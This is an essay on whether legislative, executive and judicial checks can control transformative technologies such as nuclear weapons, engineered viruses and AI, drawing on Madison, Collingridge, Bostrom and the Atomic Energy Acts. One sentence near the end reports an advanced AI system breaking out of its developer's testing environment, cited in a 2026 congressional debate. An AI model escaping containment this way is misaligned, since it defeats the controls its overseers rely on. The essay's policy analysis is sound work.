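# Checks and Balances in Representative Democracy as a Way to Control Technologies That Could Transform or End Human Society

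## What checks and balances are, and which technologies strain them

In a representative democracy, citizens elect the people who make public decisions for them. Most such democracies divide the work of governing among a legislature (Congress in the United States, Parliament in Britain) that makes the laws, an executive (a president, or a prime minister and cabinet) that carries them out, and courts that apply them to particular disputes. This division is called the separation of powers. Checks and balances are the powers each body holds to block, correct or expose the others, such as a president's veto of a bill or a court's power to set aside an unlawful order. Many Americans invoke them as a safeguard against tyranny (Boston Review, 2025), though scholars dispute whether dividing power is wise.

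The people who designed checks and balances in the eighteenth century were worried about kings, governors and overbearing assemblies. Whether these checks can also control a technology able to change or end human society depends partly on how they were meant to work.

### Montesquieu and Madison

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French nobleman and judge Montesquieu distinguished three powers: making laws, carrying out public decisions such as war and diplomacy, and judging crimes and disputes. He argued that liberty ends when one person or body holds the first two, because the same monarch or senate may enact tyrannical laws and then execute them tyrannically. A judge who also makes the law has arbitrary control over people's lives. He warned of the Italian republics, where one body held all three powers and informers could drop written accusations into a "lion's mouth" at any hour.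 Montesquieu took much of this from John Locke and from English writers of the time, according to Vile (1998) in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*.

Montesquieu also argued that one person should hold executive power, because the executive always needs to act quickly, while many people together usually legislate better than one. The legislature should not be able to halt the executive mid-action, but it must be able to examine afterwards how the executive has carried out the laws. That examination is the root of what is now called legislative oversight, in which a legislature monitors the executive, and those it regulates, through hearings, demands for documents, reports and budgets. The scheme assumes that scrutiny after the event still comes in time to be useful.

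Forty years later, critics of the proposed US Constitution complained that it betrayed Montesquieu by mixing the branches together. James Madison, one of its drafters, replied in a newspaper essay, *The Federalist 47* (1788). He agreed that the accumulation of all powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", but pointed out that Britain, Montesquieu's own model, mixed its branches too. The king could veto laws and appointed the judges, and the House of Lords was the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu accepted a "partial agency" of each branch in the others' acts, and objected only when whoever held the whole power of one branch also held the whole power of another. Madison also found that none of the American state constitutions kept the branches fully apart, even where the text declared that they should be.

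Overlap was therefore permissible. Madison's next essay, *The Federalist 48*, argued that it was also necessary, because a branch with no share of the others' power could not defend itself. Virginia's constitution declared the three branches separate, but the legislature controlled the pay of judges and executive officials, and in some cases their tenure, so they could not resist when it took over their work. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, wrote that 173 despots would be as oppressive as one. In Pennsylvania, an official council of review reported in the 1780s that the legislature had passed laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to jury trial and altered judges' supposedly fixed salaries. Madison called such written boundaries between branches "parchment barriers".

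A share of power does little good if officials don't want to use it. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison relied on ambition to motivate them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He wanted officials to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointments and salaries, so that defending their own branch would also serve their own interest. He considered elections the primary control on government and the internal checks "auxiliary precautions". Dividing power again between the national government and the states gave a "double security".

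Madison also wrote in that essay that a government must first be able to control the governed, and then be obliged to control itself. The checks chiefly address the second task. Controlling the governed matters just as much when the danger comes from a private laboratory or company, and a government whose branches restrain each other perfectly may still fail to do it.

In the United States, the president can veto legislation, the Senate must approve the president's nominees for judgeships and senior executive posts, courts can review the acts of Congress and the president, and Congress can remove a judge or a president by supermajority. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a design in which most powers "overlap". A veto point is a body that must agree before a decision can take effect.

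### Presidential and parliamentary systems

The American system is less common than the parliamentary one. Americans elect the president and Congress separately, and Congress cannot dismiss a president just for pursuing a policy it dislikes. In a parliamentary system, the executive comes out of the legislature and stays in office only while a majority there supports it. The courts remain separate, but the other two branches largely merge. Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist, described the British version in *The Cabinet*, the first chapter of *The English Constitution* (1867), as "the nearly complete fusion" of executive and legislative powers. The cabinet was a committee that the legislature chose to rule the country, and it could dissolve the house that had chosen it.

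A majority that has put a government in office seldom votes down its bills. According to Full Fact's *When was the last time a government bill was defeated* (2025), the House of Commons last defeated a government bill at second reading, the first vote on whether a bill should go forward, in 1986. Margaret Thatcher's government, which had a majority of 144, lost its bill to reform the Sunday trading laws.

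But counting defeats probably understates the influence of members of parliament. In the summer of 2025, more than 120 Labour members threatened to vote against their own government's welfare bill, and ministers made several concessions before the vote. According to The Politics Teacher's *Parliament's influence over legislation*, the bill then passed with around 49 Labour members opposed, and the expected annual savings had shrunk from about £5 billion to £2 billion or less. Russell and Gover (2017) argue in *Legislation at Westminster* that this subtler influence makes Parliament more important than its reputation suggests. However, it mostly operates inside the governing party and depends on enough of that party's members caring about the subject.

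Party loyalty also weakens the American checks because many officials identify with their party rather than, as Madison expected, with their branch. In a 2006 law review article summarized in NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that when one party holds both Congress and the presidency, pride in its own powers will not make Congress a meaningful check. One party had held both more often than not since 1832. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein praised the article but thought it might overstate its case in places. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that members of Congress often, and quite reasonably, put a policy they want now ahead of their institution's long-term power.

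### The technologies

A dual-use technology has both beneficial or civilian uses and harmful or military ones. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, can heat water in a power station or destroy a city. Experiments that make an influenza virus spread more easily among mammals may show which wild strains to watch for, but they also create a dangerous strain. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner repair them and an intruder exploit them. Banning any of these means giving up its benefits, so lawmakers usually attempt the harder task of separating the uses.

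Existential change is change that could end humanity or permanently alter its prospects, for better or worse. A large nuclear war might cause it, and so might an engineered pathogen that spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine. With AI, people might permanently lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or such systems might do enough scientific work to eliminate most disease.

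Technologies of this sort strain the checks through speed, secrecy, dependence on specialists, and harm that the next election cannot undo.

Legislatures are slow partly because their designers wanted deliberation, and a technology can change several times while a bill passes through two chambers. In the extreme case of a nuclear launch, a president may have minutes to decide. Montesquieu gave urgent decisions to the executive, so a technology that leaves less time to decide moves power toward the executive without a constitutional amendment.

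Secrecy weakens every check, because committees, judges and voters can act only on what they know. Governments hide weapons programs from enemies, and companies hide designs from competitors, but this also hides them from the people who are supposed to oversee them.

Even with full access, few legislators or judges can assess a reactor design or a viral genome. They rely on specialists, many of whom work for the organization under scrutiny. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), describe the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. Regulators had few other experts to consult, and Kehoe's findings came to determine the safe exposure limit, which was wrong. This kind of dependence can lead to capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees.

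Elections, Madison's primary control, correct mistakes after people have felt them. That works for a bad tax, which a new majority can repeal, but not for a pathogen that has already been released. Much environmental regulation has also come after the harm began. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives the example of cars, which governments began cleaning up only after manufacturers had put millions of polluting ones on the road. The article counts this as a success, provided that nature can withstand the damage in the meantime without collapsing.

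### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard account of why it is hard to act earlier in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are clear, firms have invested, people have arranged their lives around the technology, and control is expensive and slow. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats this as nearly the same as the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. Collingridge's problem is more troubling, because a legislature that acted faster would still not know what to forbid.

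Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, seemed harmless. Industry was already using these chemicals on a large scale, in refrigerators and spray cans, when chemists found in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer.

The record shows that control sometimes succeeds, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that it always fails. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as through smoke or toxic waste, which regulators can anticipate. Civilian nuclear power was one of Collingridge's main examples, yet it has killed far fewer people than its critics feared. The article attributes this to backup safety systems, a small number of plants run by competent organizations, and almost no political opposition to the principle of strict control. Control is harder when the harm works by an unknown mechanism, depends on how people choose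 to use the technology, or comes from something too loosely defined for a rule to target. The article puts artificial intelligence in the last group.

Its claims about existential risks are more tentative. Experts disagreed beforehand about whether gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, and later new particle colliders, could cause a catastrophe. Some thought it possible and others thought the idea absurd. Scientists assessed the danger, the work went ahead, and no catastrophe followed. Either good management or luck could explain that outcome.

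Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, with small units, short construction times and low fixed costs, and keeping several alternatives open. He also thought that learning by trial and error required different interest groups to share power, each with a veto, which is close to what Madison wanted. Genus and Stirling include this point, but most people who cite the dilemma leave it out. Collingridge's advice is of little help when the first error could leave no chance to correct it.

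### One project and seven checks

Suppose an American company wants to engineer a virus that spreads among wild animals and immunizes them against rabies. The federal government provides part of the money, and investors provide the rest. Similar methods could produce a virus that spreads among people.

Much depends on the default, meaning what happens if no public body acts. If the law requires approval in advance, as it does for an American nuclear power station, the company has to wait, and any veto point on the way to approval can end the project. If no law covers the work, the company simply begins. The veto points in Congress then protect it, because a ban needs all of them to agree. Suppose that this is how matters stand, and that the project meets each check in turn:

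- Congress can pass a statute that forbids the work or requires a license for it. Both chambers must agree and the president must sign, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto, and the company keeps working in the meantime.
- A congressional committee can summon the company's scientists and demand its records. It may learn something alarming, but it cannot close the laboratory itself.
- Congress can leave the project out of the next appropriation, a law that lets the government spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. The company may then find more investors.
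- A regulator can inspect the laboratory or refuse permission to release the virus, provided that an existing statute gives it authority over organisms of this kind.
- A neighbor can sue, and a judge may suspend a permit that the regulator granted without a study the law requires. The judge decides whether the permit was lawful, which is a different matter from whether the virus is safe.
- The state where the laboratory stands can impose its own ban, unless federal law displaces state law on the subject (lawyers call this preemption). The company can also move to another state.
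- Voters can replace the officials who let the project go ahead, at an election that may be almost two years away. If the virus has escaped by then, the new officials inherit it.

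## Arguments for and against dividing power over dangerous technologies

If the rabies project needed approval, anyone with a veto could prevent a catastrophe but could also block a good vaccine. Writers on dangerous technologies disagree about whether more vetoes make people safer. Some think that technologies that could kill millions should require wider consent than ordinary public business. Others would leave them to a single decision-maker who can act quickly, a small group of experts, or a state strong enough to watch everybody.

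### Consent to war

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of aesthetics, makes the case for wide consent in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She starts from the social contract, the idea that people form governments to stop injuring one another. According to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she argues that a society does this by making injury hard to carry out, and that the US Constitution makes war hard in two ways. Congress has to declare it, and then many citizens have to be willing to fight it. The second condition has sometimes mattered, as when some 250,000 soldiers deserted the Confederate army during the Civil War, which Scarry considers a big reason for its defeat.

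Nuclear weapons remove both conditions, because no army has to agree to their use and an enemy's missiles may arrive before Congress can vote. Scarry calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because a very small number of people can use them to kill a very large number. The Los Angeles Times' *North Korea’s new law is far from the only nuclear threat* (2022) extends the point to all nine nuclear states, each of which lets one person or a tiny group start a launch. Scarry concludes that a country cannot keep both the weapons and its constitution, and that it should give up the weapons.

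She also complains that citizens don't know what their leaders are contemplating. Presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons on at least nine occasions. The public knew about only one of them at the time, the Cuban missile crisis, and learned of the others 30 or 40 years later.

Scarry's history of Congress is less convincing. Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of atomic weapons, and she blames the weapons. But presidents fought in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration, using conventional forces and large numbers of draftees, so the weapons can't be the only cause.

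The premise about speed is also weaker than it looks. A president has only minutes to decide because an enemy could destroy land-based missiles before launch. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control*, a 2015 review of Scarry's book, points out that taking these missiles off high alert would give the president hours or days to consult Congress, since submarines could still retaliate. The review adds that nuclear states had cut the world's stock from more than 60,000 warheads in the late 1980s to about 10,000, which suggests that the choice is not simply between the constitution and nuclear weapons.

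However, a president who has time to consult Congress does not necessarily have to do so. Van Buuren (2025), in *The arsenal and the ballot box*, compares different ideas of what nuclear strategy requires and finds that some leave more room for democratic control than others, but that none leaves enough. Scarry seems right that a ruler who needs an army has to persuade people, whatever the law says, while a ruler who does not need one faces only the checks written into law. The same would be true of a small group trying to seize power with AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials.

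### Energy and expertise

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton gave the classic argument for concentrating power. He argued that a good government needs an energetic executive, above all to protect the country from foreign attack. He wanted executive power to belong to one person, because one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than any group. He cited the Roman Republic, which often turned to a temporary dictator in an emergency. He also thought that a single executive would be easier to hold responsible, because the members of a council can blame each other until nobody knows who was at fault.

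Hamilton wanted one person to carry out decisions, but in the same essay he welcomed delay and disagreement in the legislature, where they encourage deliberation and restrain the majority. His reasoning supports letting a president respond quickly to an attack or an epidemic. It does not support letting the president alone decide whether to build a new weapon, because development takes years and leaves time for a vote. Two advantages he claimed for a single executive, secrecy and accountability, also conflict. Secrecy helps an executive act, but voters cannot hold a president responsible for something they will not hear about for 30 years.

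Others would give power to the people who know most. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, states this case before rejecting it. Robert Dahl was an American political scientist, and he took the word "guardians" from Plato's *Republic*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Good rulers need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to pursue the public good.
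- Some public questions, and nuclear strategy most of all, are too complex for most citizens and too important to get wrong.
- Scientists, officers and other specialists have the necessary qualities to a satisfactory degree, or could acquire them through training.
- These specialists should therefore govern such questions.

Dahl thought that probably no other area of policy supported the argument for guardianship, or rule by a specially qualified few, better than nuclear weapons did. If the argument fails there, it is unlikely to succeed for nuclear reactors or gene splicing.

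Dahl rejected it mainly because the hardest nuclear questions are moral rather than technical. They include whether it is permissible to threaten an attack that it would be wrong to carry out, which targets are acceptable given that even strikes on military bases would kill millions of civilians, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Knowing a lot about missiles does not help answer these questions, and Dahl suspected that it might even dull a person's moral sense.

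Dahl was also unimpressed by the specialists' technical record. As late as 1982, the warning center of the American air defense command had no reliable emergency power supply. He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a flu that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people chose the certain option, but when the researchers described the same outcomes in different words, most chose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents reversed themselves as often as naive ones.

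This finding shows only that experts are as prone to this mistake as voters, and most voters know much less about missiles. Dahl's case for democracy therefore depends more on whether people can correct a mistake. Citizens who delegate power can take it back, whereas people who hand it to guardians can recover it only by revolution. He added that subordinates distort the information they give to unchecked rulers, and that people learn to judge public questions by helping to decide them.

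This argument is good for decisions that unfold over years, such as which weapons to build, but weaker for a decision to launch them, because taking power back is little use after a full-scale nuclear war. Dahl also did not think Americans had much power to take back. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy* quotes him describing democratic control over nuclear weapons as "a control that in fact we have never had."

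### Surveillance and public deliberation

Scarry and Dahl wrote about weapons that only governments possess. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would happen if anyone could have them. He imagines that a person could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Somebody would certainly do it, and separating the legislature from the executive would be no protection, because every individual would already have the power to act.

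Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

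Bostrom then rules out the alternatives. Halting all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would not be enough if one remaining fanatic could do the damage. That leaves much stronger policing within states and much stronger government above them. As an example of such policing, he describes a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI systems monitor in real time. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP. Governments might have to build the system in advance, because a dangerous discovery could be misused within hours or days.

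He regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not say whether the benefits of surveillance and world government outweigh the dangers, which include despotism and a world order with a "single point of failure". He also suggests designing the surveillance system so that it operates only when several independent parties give permission. This veto rule would divide some of the power that his argument would otherwise concentrate.

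In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, object that Bostrom's article lists worldwide surveillance among its "policy implications" and that an aspiring autocrat could easily use it. Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency, and fear of extinction could justify almost any power. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. That might partly be because governments use such powers when a response is already going badly. They also point out that the organizations best able to run mass surveillance, such as armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states, are often the ones creating the danger.

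This last objection is strong when the danger comes from a government or a large company, but weaker against Bostrom's original worry about a lone person with a virus.

Cremer and Kemp argue that decisions about catastrophic risk should be democratic, for three reasons. First, everyone has a stake in humanity's future, so excluding anyone's view requires compelling grounds. Second, groups of people who think differently solve hard problems better than groups of similar people, even when the similar people are individually more accurate. Third, voters restrain extreme measures because they would suffer from them. They conclude that proposals to reduce such risks should pass through deliberative assemblies and then be approved by a wider group of ordinary citizens.

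The evidence that dividing power can act as a brake on dangerous technologies is that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. Famines are visible and happen repeatedly, so voters can punish a government that allows one. They can't punish a government for a catastrophe that has never happened, and politicians who face an election every few years have little reason to prepare for one. The claim that diverse groups make better decisions depends on their members having different information or methods, which a large assembly will lack if one agency briefs all of them. Cremer and Kemp also mention a common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They count this caution in the public's favor, but if the complaint is correct, it is a drawback of giving more people a say.

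In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković makes two additions to Bostrom's proposals. He wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance so that governments can find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. This would help, but Collingridge's dilemma suggests that the map will be least reliable where governments need it most. He also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who would want to destroy civilization, so an oppressive surveillance state could add to the threat it was meant to remove. His main illustration is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, whose persecution in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion. The mechanism is plausible, but a fictional example is not evidence of how often it occurs.

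Bostrom and his critics are closer on practical measures than on the general theory. Two measures he favors would not require anyone to wear a surveillance camera. One is to hold back particular dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. The other is to have a small number of closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, rather than let everyone own a machine that makes it.

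### Rival states

Another argument for concentrating power is that a democracy might otherwise lose a technological race to a dictatorship. Some technologies give a large advantage to the state that gets them first. A dictatorship can pursue one without anyone else's approval, while a democracy has to satisfy a legislature, regulators and courts. The dictatorship may therefore get the technology first, which could end the democracy along with all its checks. On this view, the democracy should loosen the checks for as long as the race lasts.

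Bostrom uses a hypothetical example to show how strongly rivalry could push people toward a disaster that nobody wants. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists at the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly concluded that it would not, but nuclear scientists got other calculations wrong. They expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. In Bostrom's example, the 1945 calculation leaves a 1% chance of ending life on Earth, and settling the matter would take ten more years. The project's leaders would want to wait, but they would also fear that Hitler would not, and they might go ahead.

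One reply is that the rival may not be close behind. By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test, Allied investigators had already found that its scientists were far from a bomb, but work on the American bomb continued. People inside a hurried project have little reason to re-examine the threat that justifies it, so it is useful to have someone outside the project who can see the intelligence and do so.

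A technological lead may also turn out to be worth little. The United States began putting several independently aimed warheads on a single missile, although critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By 1985, Dahl noted, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to missiles with a single warhead. Dahl used the episode to show that experts make mistakes, but elected officials had also approved the program.

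Cremer and Kemp object to the idea that competition makes every powerful technology inevitable. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned hostile uses of weather modification, and it seems to have curtailed further research. This is an example of restraint, but probably an easy one, because weather control never seemed likely to give countries the advantage that nuclear weapons did.

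Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, would extend the checks to rival states as well. His republican security theory starts from the claim that people are safe when something restrains those able to use violence against them. Anarchy does not provide this restraint because nothing stops one state from attacking another, and hierarchy does not because nothing stops the ruler from attacking the ruled. People therefore need an arrangement in which the parties restrain each other, which Deudney calls "negarchy". As weapons reach further and do more damage, the arrangement has to cover a larger area. According to the publisher's summary of his book *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney concludes that security in the nuclear age requires a "mutually restraining world government".

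His theory improves on the rivalry argument by treating despotism at home and attack from abroad as parts of one problem. A government that abolishes its checks to win a race replaces the danger of attack with the danger of despotism. The system he describes also differs from a world state in which one authority commands everybody, which Bostrom's hypothesis would in principle allow.

Deudney's historical example only partly supports dividing power over dangerous technologies. His article *The Philadelphian system* (2009) presents the American Union between 1787 and 1861 as a negarchy, neither a single state with one master nor a set of independent rivals. The Union lasted 74 years and then collapsed into civil war. Its founding members had also just won a war together and shared a language and legal tradition, unlike today's nuclear powers.

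The rivalry argument is strongest when a rival really is ahead and refuses any agreement that others can verify. Deudney's union is of no immediate help in that case. Even then, the rivalry argument supports faster checks, such as a small legislative committee that can meet within a day, more than it supports having none.

### What additional vetoes do

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, is the standard account of how vetoes affect policy. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding a player either narrows the range of possible changes or leaves it the same. The range shrinks most when the players want very different things. A second legislative chamber that wants exactly what the first wants adds no further constraint, which is one reason checks weaken when a single party controls several of them.

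Tsebelis's theory is about stability, and a stable policy may be unsafe. Vetoes preserve the default, whatever it is, as with the rabies project.

In an example with invented numbers, three independent bodies each have a 0.3 probability of wrongly judging a harmful project safe and a 0.9 probability of approving a good one.

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
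| It needs all three approvals | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% |
| It proceeds unless all three agree to stop it | 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 65.7% | 1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 99.9% |
| All three rely on one source and err together, under either rule | 30% | 90% |

The bodies are equally competent in the first two rows, but the harmful project is about 24 times as likely to go ahead in the second because the default is different. *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) argues for changing the default for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. The paper argues that the public should first decide whether anyone may build such a system, whereas most debate concerns only how to make it safer. It does not specify a procedure for that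 decision.

Requiring approval can stop good projects as well as harmful ones. The first rule blocks more than a quarter of good projects, while the second blocks almost none. Whether the first rule is worthwhile depends on how common harmful projects are and how much harm they do. If one project in a hundred is harmful, the first rule is better only when the harm from a harmful project is more than about 42 times the benefit of a good one. A pathogen that could start a pandemic easily exceeds that threshold, but most new consumer products do not.

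The third row shows why checks need independent information. Three approvals based on one source protect no better than a single approval, and the chance that the harmful project passes rises from 2.7% to 30%. American regulators had this problem when they depended on Kehoe for what they knew about lead. Under the second rule, however, a shared source helps, because the bodies then agree more often, including when they are right to stop the project.

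The same arithmetic applies to laboratories that can act without anyone's permission. If three of them could each run a harmful experiment, and each had a 0.3 chance of thinking it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is again 65.7%. With ten laboratories it is about 97%. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Dividing power therefore makes a dangerous act less likely when it gives more bodies a veto, as Madison's checks do, but more likely when it gives more people the ability to perform the act, which is what Bostrom fears.

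Real institutions differ from this model in several ways. They bargain, so a legislator may accept a risky project in return for jobs in the district, or a regulator may insist on changes that make a harmful project safe. They also take time to deliberate, during which a project awaiting approval may lose its investors, or a harmful project that doesn't need approval may do damage. Few decisions happen only once. A company whose harmful project is rejected under the first rule can apply again, and if the three bodies judged each application independently, ten applications would raise the chance of approval from 2.7% to about 24%.

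## Legislation: deciding who may build a technology

In practice, a legislature chooses the default either by passing a statute or by keeping existing law. A statute on a dangerous technology usually settles who may own it, who may build it, whose permission they need, how they may use it, and who is legally responsible for the harm it causes.

The US Congress has twice passed a law deciding who may develop nuclear energy. The 1946 law reserved the technology for the government, and the 1954 law let private companies use it under license. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law for AI.

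### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Few members of Congress knew about the atomic bomb before the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. By October the War Department had drafted a bill to govern the technology, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it at President Truman's request. The May-Johnson bill would have created a powerful commission, closely tied to the military, to control all sources of atomic energy and conduct all the necessary research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004).

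The department expected quick passage because it worked well with the military affairs committees of both chambers. The House sent the bill straight to its Military Affairs Committee. In the Senate, several members objected that referring the bill to Military Affairs would suggest atomic energy was only a weapon, and a dispute began over which committee should receive the bill.

The dispute mattered because a committee decides whom to hear and what text its chamber will vote on. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, proposed a special committee on atomic energy with power to write legislation. He first won the support of Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican whose own plan for a joint committee of both chambers had failed in the House. The Senate agreed on October 22. It limited the committee to 11 members, after Vandenberg argued that a larger one would spread responsibility too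 widely and that the executive would trust a smaller one with secrets. Supporters of the May-Johnson bill tried to claim the chair by seniority, but it went to McMahon.

Meanwhile, many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the War Department's bill. They objected to military control and to heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy, which they feared would cripple ordinary research. They were also angry that the House committee had at first held only one day of hearings. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who had been leaders of the wartime work, endorsed the bill. But scientists from the laboratories at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations, went to Washington and spent the autumn explaining fission to legislators and reporters. The physicist Edward Condon became scientific adviser to McMahon's committee.

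The White House then began to have its own doubts about the bill, which gave broad authority to the commission's administrator and severely limited the president's power to dismiss that official or the commissioners. Soon after the House committee approved the bill in November, Truman privately withdrew his support. This is close to what Madison predicted, since the president was defending the powers of his office. It is hard to tell whether this concern for presidential power mattered more than the scientists' campaign, which had helped turn a routine bill into a public controversy and so given the president time to reconsider.

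McMahon's committee opened its hearings on November 27. On December 20 he introduced a new bill to create a civilian agency whose commissioners the president could remove. The Senate passed an amended version on June 1, 1946. In the House, supporters of the May-Johnson bill tried and failed to send McMahon's bill back to the Military Affairs Committee for "further study". The House passed it on July 20 by 256 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on August 1, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

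The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members and owned the fissionable material, the plants that produced it and the weapons. The commission had to consult a liaison committee from the armed forces on military matters. It could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. Congress created a joint committee to oversee the commission.

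Two provisions set unusually strict defaults. Information about making weapons or fissionable material automatically became "restricted data", no matter who produced it, and stayed secret until the commission decided that publication was safe. Once a civilian use became practical, the commission had to report to Congress on its likely social, political, economic and international effects, and could not issue licenses until 90 days after Congress received the report. Few later statutes have required an assessment of a whole technology's effects on society before anyone may sell it.

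Representative Clare Boothe Luce said that many members felt torn between dislike of the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security without it. But most of the House debate was about whether the commission would keep private enterprise from profiting from the technology.

The Act's secrecy rules cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to share the work, but their agreement was secret, and Congress as a whole did not know of it. Because the executive had withheld this information, a careful legislative process produced a result that some members of Congress later regretted.

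### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

By 1954 the reasons for a government monopoly had weakened. The Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so secrecy no longer protected an American lead. President Eisenhower wanted to promote civilian uses abroad, and American manufacturers and electric utilities wanted to build reactors. The new Act let them do so with a license from the commission, which had to approve each reactor's construction and then, separately, its operation.

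| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may own fissionable material? | The government | The government, which could supply it to license holders; Congress allowed private ownership in 1964 |
| Who may own a reactor? | The government, apart from small research reactors | Companies and other bodies with a license |
| What happens if the commission does nothing? | Nobody builds a private power reactor | Nobody builds a private power reactor |
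| Who answers for it? | The commission, to the president and Congress | The license holder, under the commission's supervision |

The third row is the same for both Acts because Congress kept the requirement for advance approval when it gave up public ownership. Private companies therefore could not build first and face the regulator afterwards. The change also gave the commission a conflict of interest, because it now had to encourage the industry it licensed.

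Companies and their insurers were unwilling to face unlimited claims after a serious nuclear accident, so in 1957 Congress passed another statute, the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability at $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. The private nuclear industry came into being partly because the public had agreed to bear most of the risk of its worst accidents. Legislators who want to hold a company liable for a catastrophe face this difficulty with any technology, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

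### Why Congress could act within a year

The government already had a monopoly on atomic energy when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The army controlled the plants and the material, so the act mostly moved public property from one part of the government to another, and no company lost a business. A similar law for AI would have to take property from private owners, which the US Constitution allows only with compensation, or forbid them to continue work they had already paid for.

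Hiroshima also showed that the atomic bomb worked and what it could do, so Congress did not have to rely on forecasts. The evidence about AI has been more limited and easier to dispute. When Representative Erin Houchin argued for a federal AI bill in July 2026, she cited an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. An incident like that can persuade legislators who are already worried, but others can easily disagree about what it means.

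Finally, no established industry existed to oppose the legislation. In the 1946 debate, companies that merely hoped to enter the field already had defenders in the House, so opposition from established companies would probably have been much stronger.

A statute can pass without these conditions. The 1954 Act passed without a new shock comparable to Hiroshima and with industry already interested, and the European Union has legislated on AI with none of the three. The conditions seem to matter more for how much a statute can take away. Congress could reserve fission for the government because nobody else had it yet, which is the early stage at which Collingridge thought a technology was easy to control. The other half of his dilemma is that the harm is usually unknown at that stage, but Congress already knew it because the first public use of the technology had destroyed a city.

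The executive's attitude also mattered. In 1945 the War Department asked Congress to legislate on atomic energy, and the argument was over who should be in charge of it. In June 2026, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on AI companies.

### The Great American AI Act

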